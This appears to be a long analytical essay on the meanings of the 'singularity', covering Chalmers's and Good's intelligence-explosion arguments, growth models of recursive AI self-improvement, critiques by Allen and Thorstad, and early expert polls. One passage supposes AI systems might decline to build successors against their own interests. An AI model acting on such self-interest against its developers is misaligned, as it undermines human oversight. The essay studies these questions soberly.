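Someone who rejects this premise has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a limit. Perhaps no system can be much more intelligent than people, or perhaps people can build systems as intelligent as themselves but no more so. Chalmers could not rule this out, but it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped right at the limit.

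#### From AI+ to AI++

The third premise is Good's argument again, and in it Chalmers found the assumption that Good had left unstated. The first AI+ machine, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some ratio, for example 1.1. If AI₁ is also a better designer by the same ratio, it can build an AI₂ that is 1.1 times as intelligent as itself. AI₂ can build AI₃ in the same way, and so on.

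The argument assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis has to hold only until machines reach superintelligence. If that means a hundred times human intelligence, machines that start at the human level and improve by 10 per cent per generation would need 49 generations. Each generation would have to take about seven months for this to happen in thirty years, which is one way to read "within decades".

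Chalmers gives little direct evidence for the thesis. He suggests that a 10 per cent gain in abilities related to intelligence would probably lead to many breakthroughs, and so to an even larger gain in the next generation. As an example, he cites Turing, whose design ability he thinks was only a relatively small amount above the average person's. Turing helped to produce the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

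#### What explodes, and what could stop it

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is one measurable thing, so Chalmers also gave a version of his argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. It requires two capacities, G and H. G amplifies itself, because systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with G. Programming ability might be an example. H is a capacity people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises far enough. If both exist and nothing prevents machines from using them, G explodes and H explodes with it.

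This version makes it easier to see how an explosion could disappoint. Programs might become enormously better at writing programs without getting much better at curing diseases or settling wars. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle and treats its size as an open question. He thinks it matters less than it seems to, because a machine that was superb at design but bad at medicine might still be able to design one that was good at medicine.

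Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were motivational. People might lose interest in building AI+ as it came closer, governments might forbid it, or AI+ systems might decide that creating successors was against their interests. When he discussed this informally at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent AI+, since a foreign power might then build it first. For the same reason, one country's wish to stop may not be enough to prevent AI+.

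### Ten per cent, repeated

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were the most serious challenge to the proportionality thesis. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The table compares this with other patterns, with the original designer's intelligence set to 1.

| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 | Eventual limit |
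|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 10%, then 98% of the previous gain | 2.4 | 22 | about 130 |
| 10%, then 90% of the previous gain | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.3 | 1.6 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% … (half the previous gain) | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

Every row describes recursive self-improvement, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one without end. In the top row, the fiftieth machine is 117 times as intelligent as the original designer. In the bottom row, the machines never become more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the designer, which might be less than the difference in intelligence between two colleagues.

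Growth without a limit can still be too slow to count as an explosion. The gains in the fourth row eventually take intelligence past any number, but they need about 6 × 10^19 generations to multiply it by a hundred. Intelligence can also grow greatly when the thesis is slightly false. If each gain is 98 per cent of the one before, intelligence still grows a hundredfold, in 144 generations instead of 49.

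The bottom row can be read as the case where the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A designer that is 1.1 times as capable can then build a machine only √1.1, or about 1.049, times as intelligent as the previous best. The next factor is the square root of that, and so on, so the gains roughly halve each time. Multiplied together, the factors, including the initial 1.1, come to 1.1², or 1.21. Under Chalmers's thesis, the difficulty would rise only in direct proportion to intelligence. Two people can therefore accept every step of Good's reasoning but disagree about the explosion because they assume different exponents.

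### A speed explosion is something else

Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doubling times, described earlier, concerns how fast computers run. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. Machines might become a million times faster without having better ideas, or they might become more intelligent over centuries without running faster.

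Gains in speed and intelligence could reinforce each other. In Chalmers's example, each machine takes two years of its own subjective time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. As in Solomonoff's series, infinitely many generations would then fit into four years. But even if physics allowed this, greater speed would not make up for diminishing gains in intelligence. If those gains halved with each generation, the total improvement after four years would be only 21 per cent.

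In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If the computer speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, nothing changes for them, except that the world outside appears to slow down. People outside see the activity accelerate until they can no longer follow it. They may eventually see only noise, because perfectly compressed information looks random. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might happen without anyone, inside or outside, being able to observe it.

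Speed matters more when only the minds get faster. They have more time to think about each observation, so they should make better decisions, but they get less new information per hour of thought. Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. This applies to research as well, since a chemist who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for the reaction to finish.

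Extra computing power could also go into creating more minds. No individual mind would be more intelligent, but a larger society can produce more inventions in a year. Hutter notes that decisions do not reliably improve when more people make them.

He also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, a player that never loses cannot improve, however fast it thinks. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer can search the whole game to find it. Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on their scale the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI. AIXI needs infinite computing power, so real machines can only approach it.

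A maximum level of intelligence seems to rule out unlimited growth, but people may be so far below it that progress towards it would look like an explosion to them. Hutter thinks this is plausible but admits that nobody knows where humans are on the scale.

His chess example shows how easily the choice of scale can mislead. Suppose perfect play scores 1 and a program's score I rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a year, with no explosion. If researchers instead report 1/(1 − I), the same program scores 10 when I reaches 0.9, 1,000 when it reaches 0.999, and infinity at the end of the year. Chalmers similarly warns that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. A graph of "intelligence" can therefore show whether there will be an explosion only if its scale measures something that matters, such as how much design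 work a machine can do.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves thought that the process would stall much earlier. Their article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in October 2011, was mainly a reply to Kurzweil's date of 2045. According to *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that none of these was likely by 2045.

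Allen and Greaves's main reason was what they called the complexity brake. The further scientists get in understanding a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, so each further step takes more work. Faster computers do not change this. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they supposed that the singularity might one day occur but would be "a very long time coming".

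Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read the 2005 book whose title he was parodying. His more substantial reply was that the brain is less complicated than it looks. It grows from a genome that contains far less information than the finished brain, so much of its structure must come from repeating the same patterns.

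A better reply is that people can build a capable system without understanding it. Evolution produced intelligence without any understanding, and Chalmers had already pointed to learning and artificial evolution as routes to AI. Developers have since produced today's language models by training large networks, without a detailed theory of the brain and with only a partial understanding of how the networks work. The brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it did not prevent this progress in AI.

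Later improvements could still slow if the easy gains run out and further progress requires understanding, because AI researchers would then face the same growing complexity as human ones. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this part of the objection much more general.

### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that machines can have general intelligence and may approach the human level. He disputes only the claim that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by orders of magnitude. He considers this so unlikely at the outset that believing it would require very strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

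First, good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves rather than the researchers, so replacing people with machines would not remove it.

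Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous but the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Improving AI may involve mining materials, building factories and generating electricity, and any one slow step can limit the pace of the whole process.

Physical limits and cost are further obstacles. The smallest transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom, chips overheat if too much power passes through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars.

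His last reason is that large gains in computing power seem to bring only modest gains in performance. Transistor counts on the best chips grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement.

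Thorstad then finds two mistakes in Chalmers's example of Turing. The example covers one moment at the start of computing, before anyone had made the easiest advances, so it cannot show that high returns would last through many generations. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, and Turing's machines could not design anything. Both criticisms seem right, so the example supports the thesis only weakly, if at all.

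#### How much the objections prove

The fishing argument is less decisive than it looks. Thorstad reports that between 1971 and 2014, researchers had to increase their effort eighteenfold to keep transistor counts doubling every two years, a large decline in productivity per researcher. But an eighteenfold increase is only about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled more than twenty times in that period, or about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had been doing the research, and their contribution had grown in proportion to their transistor counts, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity.

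Thorstad uses the same figures against Bostrom, who had modelled an intelligence explosion as optimisation power (the effort applied to improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence). Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been rising, which is true of the effort per doubling. However, Bostrom's formula uses effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last. The effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold.

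The argument then depends on Thorstad's last reason. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double what it contributes to research. If intelligence grows only with the logarithm of computing power, even very rapid progress in hardware would add little to the loop.

But the evidence for this also depends on the scale. Chess ratings, one of Thorstad's main examples, are logarithmic, so a 400-point lead gives the stronger player odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade. Thorstad can fairly ask which scale defenders of the singularity mean, and he is right that they have rarely said. The same question applies to his own evidence, because neither ratings nor odds measure how much a machine adds to AI research.

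Chalmers had a partial answer to diminishing returns. Even a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce some of the effects of an explosion. Thousands of fast, tireless researchers at the level of a good human scientist could change the world without becoming a hundred times more intelligent. But this is a weaker claim than the one Thorstad disputes, since it doesn't require machines to surpass people as far as people surpass mice.

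### From intelligence to returns on research

One way to avoid the argument about scales is to measure the self-improvement loop directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, took a step toward this by recasting Good's argument as one about growth rates. He treats intelligence as something like capital. A mind invests its thinking in becoming better at thinking, and he asks what return it earns on that investment.

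Recent work applies this question to AI research. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which speeds up research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done doubles. If r is more than 1, the extra researchers outweigh the extra difficulty and each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, while if r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer.

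The next table covers ten doublings in software efficiency, the first of which takes one year. Together, they make the software about a thousand times more efficient.

| r | Each doubling takes | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 25 |
| 1 | the same time | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 6.3 |
| 2 | 29% less time | 3.3 |

In the growth equation at the start, a equals 1 − 1/r, so growth is hyperbolic when r is above 1. Because r already includes falling research productivity, evidence that ideas are getting harder to find refutes an explosion only if they are getting harder fast enough to push r below 1. Even then growth continues, and with r at 0.8 a thousandfold gain still arrives within a working lifetime.

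Two papers published in 2025 by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, use this approach. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, improve chip designs, and produce more chips by automating the factories and their supply chains. An explosion might involve the software loop alone, the first two together, or all three.

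The software loop could run fastest because it needs no new equipment, whereas new chip designs have to be manufactured and new factories take years to build. But a software-only explosion would have a fixed supply of computing power, while the wider loops can keep adding more. Several of Thorstad's examples, such as mines and power stations, would slow the wider loops much more than the software loop.

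Hutter thought an explosion with fixed computing power was implausible, even with better algorithms. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reach a different view by comparing how quickly algorithms have improved with how quickly research effort has grown. They judge that r may well be above 1, but with much uncertainty, partly because nobody measures research effort or software progress very precisely. Past progress also came from human researchers whose supply of computing power was growing quickly, so it may be a poor guide to AI researchers whose supply is fixed.

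#### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires chips. If the number of automated researchers rises a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, most of the researchers may end up waiting to run experiments.

Suppose, for example, that research output depends equally on thinking and experiments, and is proportional to the square root of their product. If only the thinking grows, doubling it raises output by 41 per cent instead of 100. The loop then accelerates only if r is above 2. With r at 1.2, which gave an explosion in the table, each doubling would take 26 per cent longer than the last.

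Defenders of the software explosion reply that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many such experiments. Better researchers may also choose more informative ones. This helps most when small experiments predict what will happen in large models. But some improvements may show up only in the largest training runs, and developers tend to use better algorithms to train more capable models rather than to save computing power. The biggest disagreement about software-only explosions is now probably how far thinking can replace experiments, which is hard to settle by argument alone.

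#### What researchers had found by 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and co-authors reported that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. AI tools may save researchers a great deal of time while progress still depends mostly on hiring more people and buying more chips. In that case, progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced an R&D automation index in 2026 to track how far AI has automated the company's research and development. Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration. It can observe its research more closely than outsiders can, but it is also measuring its own product.

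This result is compatible with a lot of automation. If AI did a quarter of research work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, progress would be only a third faster. Doubling the pace would require AI to do half the work instantly, and a tenfold acceleration would require nine-tenths. The acceleration could therefore stay modest for a long time and then rise steeply as the last human tasks disappeared. A high share of automated work is not by itself evidence of an explosion, because the remaining tasks may include those that are hardest to automate.

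A doubling of research speed would also not be enough to establish an intelligence explosion, which requires the speed-up itself to keep growing as each generation of AI contributes to the next. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then had no further effect, progress would continue at a faster but otherwise ordinary pace. To detect a growing speed-up, researchers would have to measure the pace of progress across several generations and separate AI's contribution from that of additional staff and chips.

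## Yudkowsky and Sandberg: the meanings sorted, and why the intelligence explosion is discussed most

An intelligence explosion is only one meaning of "singularity", and Good never used the word for it. Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate the meanings in a short essay for the blog of the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI. He divided the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim. He called the prediction limit the "event horizon".

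| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will be far stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds exist |
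| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement, and machines rapidly become superintelligent |

Yudkowsky compares the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission sets off more than one other on average. If each improvement in intelligence leads to an average of 0.99 further improvements of the same size, the first one produces about 100 in total before the process dies out. If the average is 1.01, the total passes two million after a thousand rounds and keeps growing. But after the first hundred rounds the totals are only 64 and 173, so an early observer could struggle to tell which process will die out and which will keep growing.

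Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He doesn't explain how the core claims support each other, but the reasoning may be that if technology accelerates, the means of raising intelligence arrive sooner. More intelligent minds then produce more technology and make the future stranger, though any of these links could fail.

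### Where the strong claims collide

Yudkowsky illustrates a contradiction with someone who extrapolates Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099. This person assumes that superhuman minds are predictable, contrary to the strong event-horizon claim, and that progress will keep its old pace after machines that think at the speed of transistors take over the research.

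The second assumption can lead to large errors. Suppose that computing power doubles every two years and that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2045. The curve then predicts 27 more doublings by 2099. If the new machines do the engineering a hundred times faster than people, those doublings take about six and a half months, and the curve's date for the last one is wrong by more than fifty years.

Kurzweil could reply that his curves already include help from machines, because engineers have always used existing computers to design the next ones. But people did the hardest thinking throughout the century his data cover. A model by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Sandberg reproduces, shows why this matters. Let X be the world's knowledge, and suppose that computer speed V rises exponentially with it, so that V = e^X. If a fixed number of people do all the research without help, X grows at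 a steady rate and V doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. If computers also contribute in proportion to their speed, the equation becomes

dX/dt = 1 + e^X

and its solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0. Long before that date, V is almost exactly exponential. If its doubling time is two years at first, the true curve is less than 1 per cent above the exponential fourteen years before the singularity. It is 58 per cent above it about three years before, and more than ten times as high three and a half months before. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record until shortly before the curve failed.

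Moravec thought it far too optimistic to assume that speed rises exponentially with knowledge, but he also found singularities under weaker assumptions. Kurzweil objected that it was hard to justify knowledge growing in proportion to a power of itself greater than one, and he preferred a logarithmic factor. A small change in that factor can produce a singularity. Growth at the rate X·(1 + log X) gives a double exponential, which is finite at every date, while growth at the rate X·(1 + (log X)²) reaches infinity in finite time. The world's knowledge probably can't be measured precisely enough to choose between them.

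This objection applies only to the part of a curve that comes after machines take over research. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could be right even if an explosion followed in 2030. His 2045 date is more vulnerable to it, because that date depends on the curve holding for another sixteen years.

A strict prediction limit also allows forecasts of when superhuman minds will appear. Vinge could consistently estimate that date from hardware trends and then decline to predict what those minds would do. Kurzweil can't accept the same limit, since he forecasts that people will merge with AI and become a billion times more intelligent.

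The intelligence explosion also conflicts with the prediction limit, though Yudkowsky's example doesn't test this pair. Anyone who claims that machines will keep improving themselves until they approach physical limits is predicting what superhuman minds will do. If nobody could predict anything about such minds, nobody could rule out that the first one would lose interest in building a second. An explosion is compatible only with a milder limit, under which people can foresee that machines will become more capable but not how they will use their abilities.

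Yudkowsky's thesis about the strong claims therefore holds mainly for the period after smarter-than-human minds exist. Until then, progress could follow reliable curves while both an intelligence explosion and a limit on prediction approach.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

Before Yudkowsky separated three meanings of the singularity, Bostrom had distinguished Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, part of Hanson's 1998 discussion. Sandberg later collected nine meanings from the literature.

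| Meaning | What it refers to | Proponents Sandberg names |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential or faster growth of technology, with economic and social change | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of more technology | Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky |
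| Emergence of superintelligence | The arrival of smarter-than-human minds | Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future unpredictable | Vinge |
| Phase transition | A shift to a new form of organisation, such as posthumans succeeding humanity | Teilhard de Chardin, Turchin, Heylighen |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection brings rewards and instability until a crisis changes the system | Sornette, West |
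| Inflexion point | The point on an S-curve where acceleration turns into deceleration | Extropian FAQ, Modis |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite in finite time | Few, if any |

Sandberg's three main groups of meanings are accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, which matches Yudkowsky's division. He adds that a singularity might affect one small group or the whole economy, and that it might run at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history.

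Using one of the less common meanings can greatly change the date of the singularity. D. J. LePoire modelled the growth of physics as an S-curve with its midpoint in 1925, so physics had its singularity about a century ago if the term means an inflexion point. If it means a phase transition, Hanson's growth modes imply that humanity has already been through more than one, including the changes to farming and industry.

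Yudkowsky would reject some of these meanings because they are only definitions. The Extropian FAQ, an early transhumanist document, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest. Yudkowsky asked what would make that time interesting and what would follow from it. He thinks a school of thought needs premises that lead to a conclusion. This is a good test of whether a claim deserves discussion, but a survey maker can't use it to find out what respondents have in mind.

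Sandberg's list also places the Singularity Institute under the emergence of superintelligence, because the institute's website defined the Singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence". That could happen without an intelligence explosion.

### How each could happen without the others

An intelligence explosion could have a predictable outcome. Suppose engineers ask a machine to design the most efficient solar panel possible, and they have a reliable way to make every successor keep this goal. Within a month, the machines redesign themselves until they are a thousand times more capable. No engineer can follow their work, but people can still predict that the panels will approach the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows and then stop improving.

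One contributor to Hanson's discussion defended this kind of forecast by arguing that even a dominant AI probably couldn't send signals faster than light or copy an unknown quantum state, and that computer scientists have proved some problems have no efficient solution. But the solar-panel forecast, like Bostrom's list of likely end states, works only if engineers can fix the machines' goal.

People might also build superhuman minds without an intelligence explosion. Sandberg calls one version a linear takeover. For example, the least capable adult might score 95 on some scale and the most capable 105, while engineers improve their machines by one point a year. Machines that start at zero would spend 95 years below everyone and then pass the whole human range in ten. The public might remember those ten years as an explosion, although progress never sped up.

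Such machines could still transform the economy. In a model by Hanson that Sandberg describes, machines replace workers once they become cheap enough. Because factories can produce machines much faster than people can raise children, the economy starts doubling within months. The model doesn't assume that faster economic growth speeds up technological progress.

The philosopher Max More doubted that human-level AI would lead quickly to anything much more intelligent. He argued that human scientists already have that level of intelligence and have not yet produced a higher one. Smarter machines might take decades or centuries to develop, he thought, and would then have to work with slower people and institutions. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk, Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvements by human developers may produce very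 large leaps in capability before AI systems start improving themselves.

Finally, technology could accelerate without superhuman minds or a prediction limit. Computing, gene sequencing and solar power could improve faster and faster throughout this century because people use each year's tools to make better ones. The machines could remain specialised, and forecasters who extrapolate the curves could keep being right. In Chislenko's example, if programmers can model a small insect now, and computers have a million times more memory and speed in forty years, "all we'll get is a lot of very fast insects".

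The independence isn't quite complete, since an intelligence explosion would by definition accelerate at least one technology, AI. But it could interrupt a century of steady growth, without a long period of acceleration beforehand.

### Why technical writers chose the explosion

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote that they avoided the word "singularity" because people associate it with several claims the two writers did not intend to defend. They did not assume that Moore's law continues, that faster computers think faster, or that technological trends are exponential, so refuting Kurzweil's curves would not refute their argument. They also avoided detailed stories about the future, because a story with many steps is improbable even if each step is likely. For example, a story with ten independent steps, each 90 per cent likely, has only a 35 per cent chance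 of being entirely right.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) complained that writers had used the word "singularity" confusedly and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He replaced it with more precise terms and kept the idea of an intelligence explosion. He thought an explosion would bring major existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, so it deserved serious study even if it were fairly unlikely. A plainer term might also have helped with the people Yudkowsky had complained about earlier, who dismissed the singularity as "geek religion" without having come across any of the three claims.

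The renaming of the Singularity Institute is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI (2013) announced the reasons. Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil co-founded, had acquired the institute's annual Singularity Summit the month before. The institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organisations. During its market research, researchers also said they could feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI added that the new name suited its growing emphasis on technical research, but expressed no doubt about the singularity as a concept. The claim that the word "has pretty much lost its meaning" comes from a reader's comment on *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, a discussion of the change on the LessWrong forum.

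The renaming may still have influenced usage, because afterwards the best-known organisation with "Singularity" in its name was associated with Kurzweil, while the one that studied AI risk had dropped the word. Bostrom's book may have influenced usage too, though both influences are inferences. Brundage wrote in *Superintelligence review* that discussion of long-term AI risk had previously been mostly confined to conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and journalistic books. A rigorous book that reached more people would probably have spread its vocabulary.

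The form of the explosion argument probably mattered more than any of these events, because people can accept or reject its premises one at a time, as Chalmers showed. Thorstad sorts earlier critics by the assumption they attack. Some doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept, and others doubt that machines will reach the human level soon. Thorstad himself attacks the assumption of accelerating growth. Critics have less to dispute in a curve, because someone can extend it without explaining what drives it. They have even less to dispute in a strict prediction limit, since it rules out discussion of what comes next.

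The intelligence explosion also has a specific mechanism, so people can ask whether each machine would be able to design a better one. The idea gave researchers who worried about AI risk a reason to act early, because if machines could quickly become much more capable than people, there might be very little time to correct a mistake in the machines' goals. Slower progress could also be risky, but early action would seem less urgent.

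People close to the institute had already begun to prefer this interpretation. The *FAI FAQ draft*, written for a guide to "Friendly AI", cites Yudkowsky's three meanings but reverses their order, putting the intelligence explosion first. According to its wiki, LessWrong broadly focuses on this interpretation. This is limited evidence, and it comes from a community in which Yudkowsky was unusually influential.

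### Judging the readings by four criteria

The best meaning of "singularity" might be the one closest to what its first users meant, the one people use now, the one easiest to test against evidence, or the one that makes the clearest question for experts. These criteria don't all favour the intelligence explosion.

#### Fidelity to the first uses

Yudkowsky himself says the original meaning is Vinge's event horizon. He credits Vinge with coining the word, overlooking its earlier use in Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. But the intelligence explosion was not the original meaning there either, because Ulam did not mention intelligent machines.

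The intelligence explosion partly meets this criterion because Vinge's 1993 essay includes runaway progress. However, in 1998 Vinge told Hanson's group that a singularity could have a hard (sudden) or soft (gradual) takeoff. He thought a very hard takeoff most likely, but he also listed a scenario called Metaman, which would probably begin very gently. He recalled someone at a 1982 conference saying that this version had happened centuries ago. Vinge's notes for a talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), begin with the possibility that people would "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. By this criterion, the prediction limit ranks first and the arrival of superhuman minds a close second.

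#### Actual usage

Public and technical usage differ. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Bostrom, described the Singularity to general readers as a moment of transformation in which accelerating advances could converge. This is close to Kurzweil's meaning, which his books brought to a large public. Some sources still combine several meanings. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines it partly as a radical discontinuity in history triggered by AIs far more intelligent than people.

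Technical writing discusses the intelligence explosion more than the other meanings of "singularity". Thorstad calls growth through recursive self-improvement "perhaps the best-known form" of the singularity hypothesis, and EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* treats "technological singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion. The idea also caught on among AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but AISafety.info reports that they no longer use the word "singularity" much.

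The term "intelligence explosion" may also be getting vaguer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) introduces its subject as AI that could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. A reader could easily take this for a form of accelerating change.

#### Testability

Accelerating change is the easiest meaning of "singularity" to test today. People can measure computing prices or economic output over decades, and a curve that predicts a date can be proved wrong, as the population curve was. Sandberg thinks historical growth data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because neither has to follow from an existing trend.

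In *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, Sandberg (2011) suggested other evidence to look for. One kind is feedback loops with increasing returns, since even small increasing returns can produce radical growth in his models. Another is progress towards AI or brain emulation, because minds that are cheap to copy would probably make growth extremely rapid. This evidence bears only indirectly on the intelligence explosion, whose central claim becomes testable once AI systems do enough AI research for people to measure whether each generation speeds up the next. The strict prediction limit is the hardest to test. Almost any successful forecast about superhuman minds would refute it, but nobody can check such a forecast until those minds exist.

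#### Usefulness in a question to experts

A good survey question describes an event that respondents would recognise if it happened, and is about something they know. A question about the prediction limit doesn't meet either condition very well, because forecasters would have to predict when forecasting will fail, and they might never agree on whether it had. Questions about accelerating change can be very clear. For instance, researchers could ask when $1,000 will buy a certain amount of computing power, but the answer wouldn't show whether the respondent expects human life to change.

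An intelligence explosion is a better subject for a survey of AI researchers, who know something about how people improve AI systems, but the question still has to specify a pace. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an explosion very likely, according to AISafety.info, but he expects a slow takeoff in which growth becomes extremely fast only later. If a survey doesn't mention speed, he and someone who expects the whole explosion to happen in a week could both answer yes.

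To find out whether experts expect an intelligence explosion, researchers have to ask them whether AI's work on AI will cause progress to speed up, and by how much. Asking only whether the economy will start doubling every few months after human-level AI arrives isn't enough, because someone who expects Hanson's mass-produced machine workers could answer yes without expecting machines to improve themselves. Someone who expects the gains to fizzle out could also answer yes if asked only whether AI will help to design better AI.

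With that wording, the intelligence explosion is the best meaning of "the singularity" for surveys of AI experts and for most technical arguments. Vinge's meaning is still better for a history of the word, and many people in a poll of the general public would probably think of Kurzweil's.

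## Four polls from 2008 to 2016: asking by name and asking by definition

In 2008, a magazine and a scientific society each asked experts about the "singularity" by name. Two later surveys of experts left the word out and described an event instead. None of these early polls asked whether AI's work on AI would speed up progress.

### IEEE Spectrum's ten technologists, 2008

IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of a worldwide association of engineers called the IEEE, devoted its June 2008 issue to the singularity. The journalist Glenn Zorpette introduced the subject in *Waiting for the Rapture*. He started with people who hope to live forever by uploading their minds into computers. He then described the singularity as a series of superintelligent machines that produce smarter successors within weeks or days, followed by explosive economic growth and an event horizon. Near the end, he wrote that the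 movement had split into competing hypotheses, all centred on the idea of a conscious machine.

This covers most of the meanings in Yudkowsky's and Sandberg's lists and adds immortality and consciousness, neither of which Good's argument needs. Nanowerk's *The singularity* (2008), which announced the issue, likewise put superintelligent machines, the transfer of minds and machine consciousness on one "spectrum of the singularity".

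The magazine also collected short statements about the singularity from well-known people in technology and science. Ten of these statements appear in Andy Ross's edited copy of the special report. Several respondents gave their own definitions, no two of which match. The table lists the eight clearest answers.

| Respondent | Verdict on the singularity | What the person had in mind |
|---|---|---|
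| Steven Pinker, psychologist | No reason to believe in it | Processing power that solves every problem |
| Jeff Hawkins, founder of Palm Computing | Never | Runaway growth in machine intelligence |
| Gordon Moore, co-founder of Intel | Unlikely, at least for a long time | Machines as complex as a whole human being |
| T.J. Rodgers, founder of a chip company | Does not believe in it | Something other than exponential progress |
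| Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist | Perhaps someday, but probably not for two centuries | People no longer being the highest sentient beings |
| Gordon Bell, computer designer | Basically supports the idea | Computers that know all that people know and solve problems better |
| John Casti, modeller of complex systems | On a sound footing | A new species that ends human supremacy |
| Jim Fruchterman, social entrepreneur | Plausible | A major shift in the rate of technological change |

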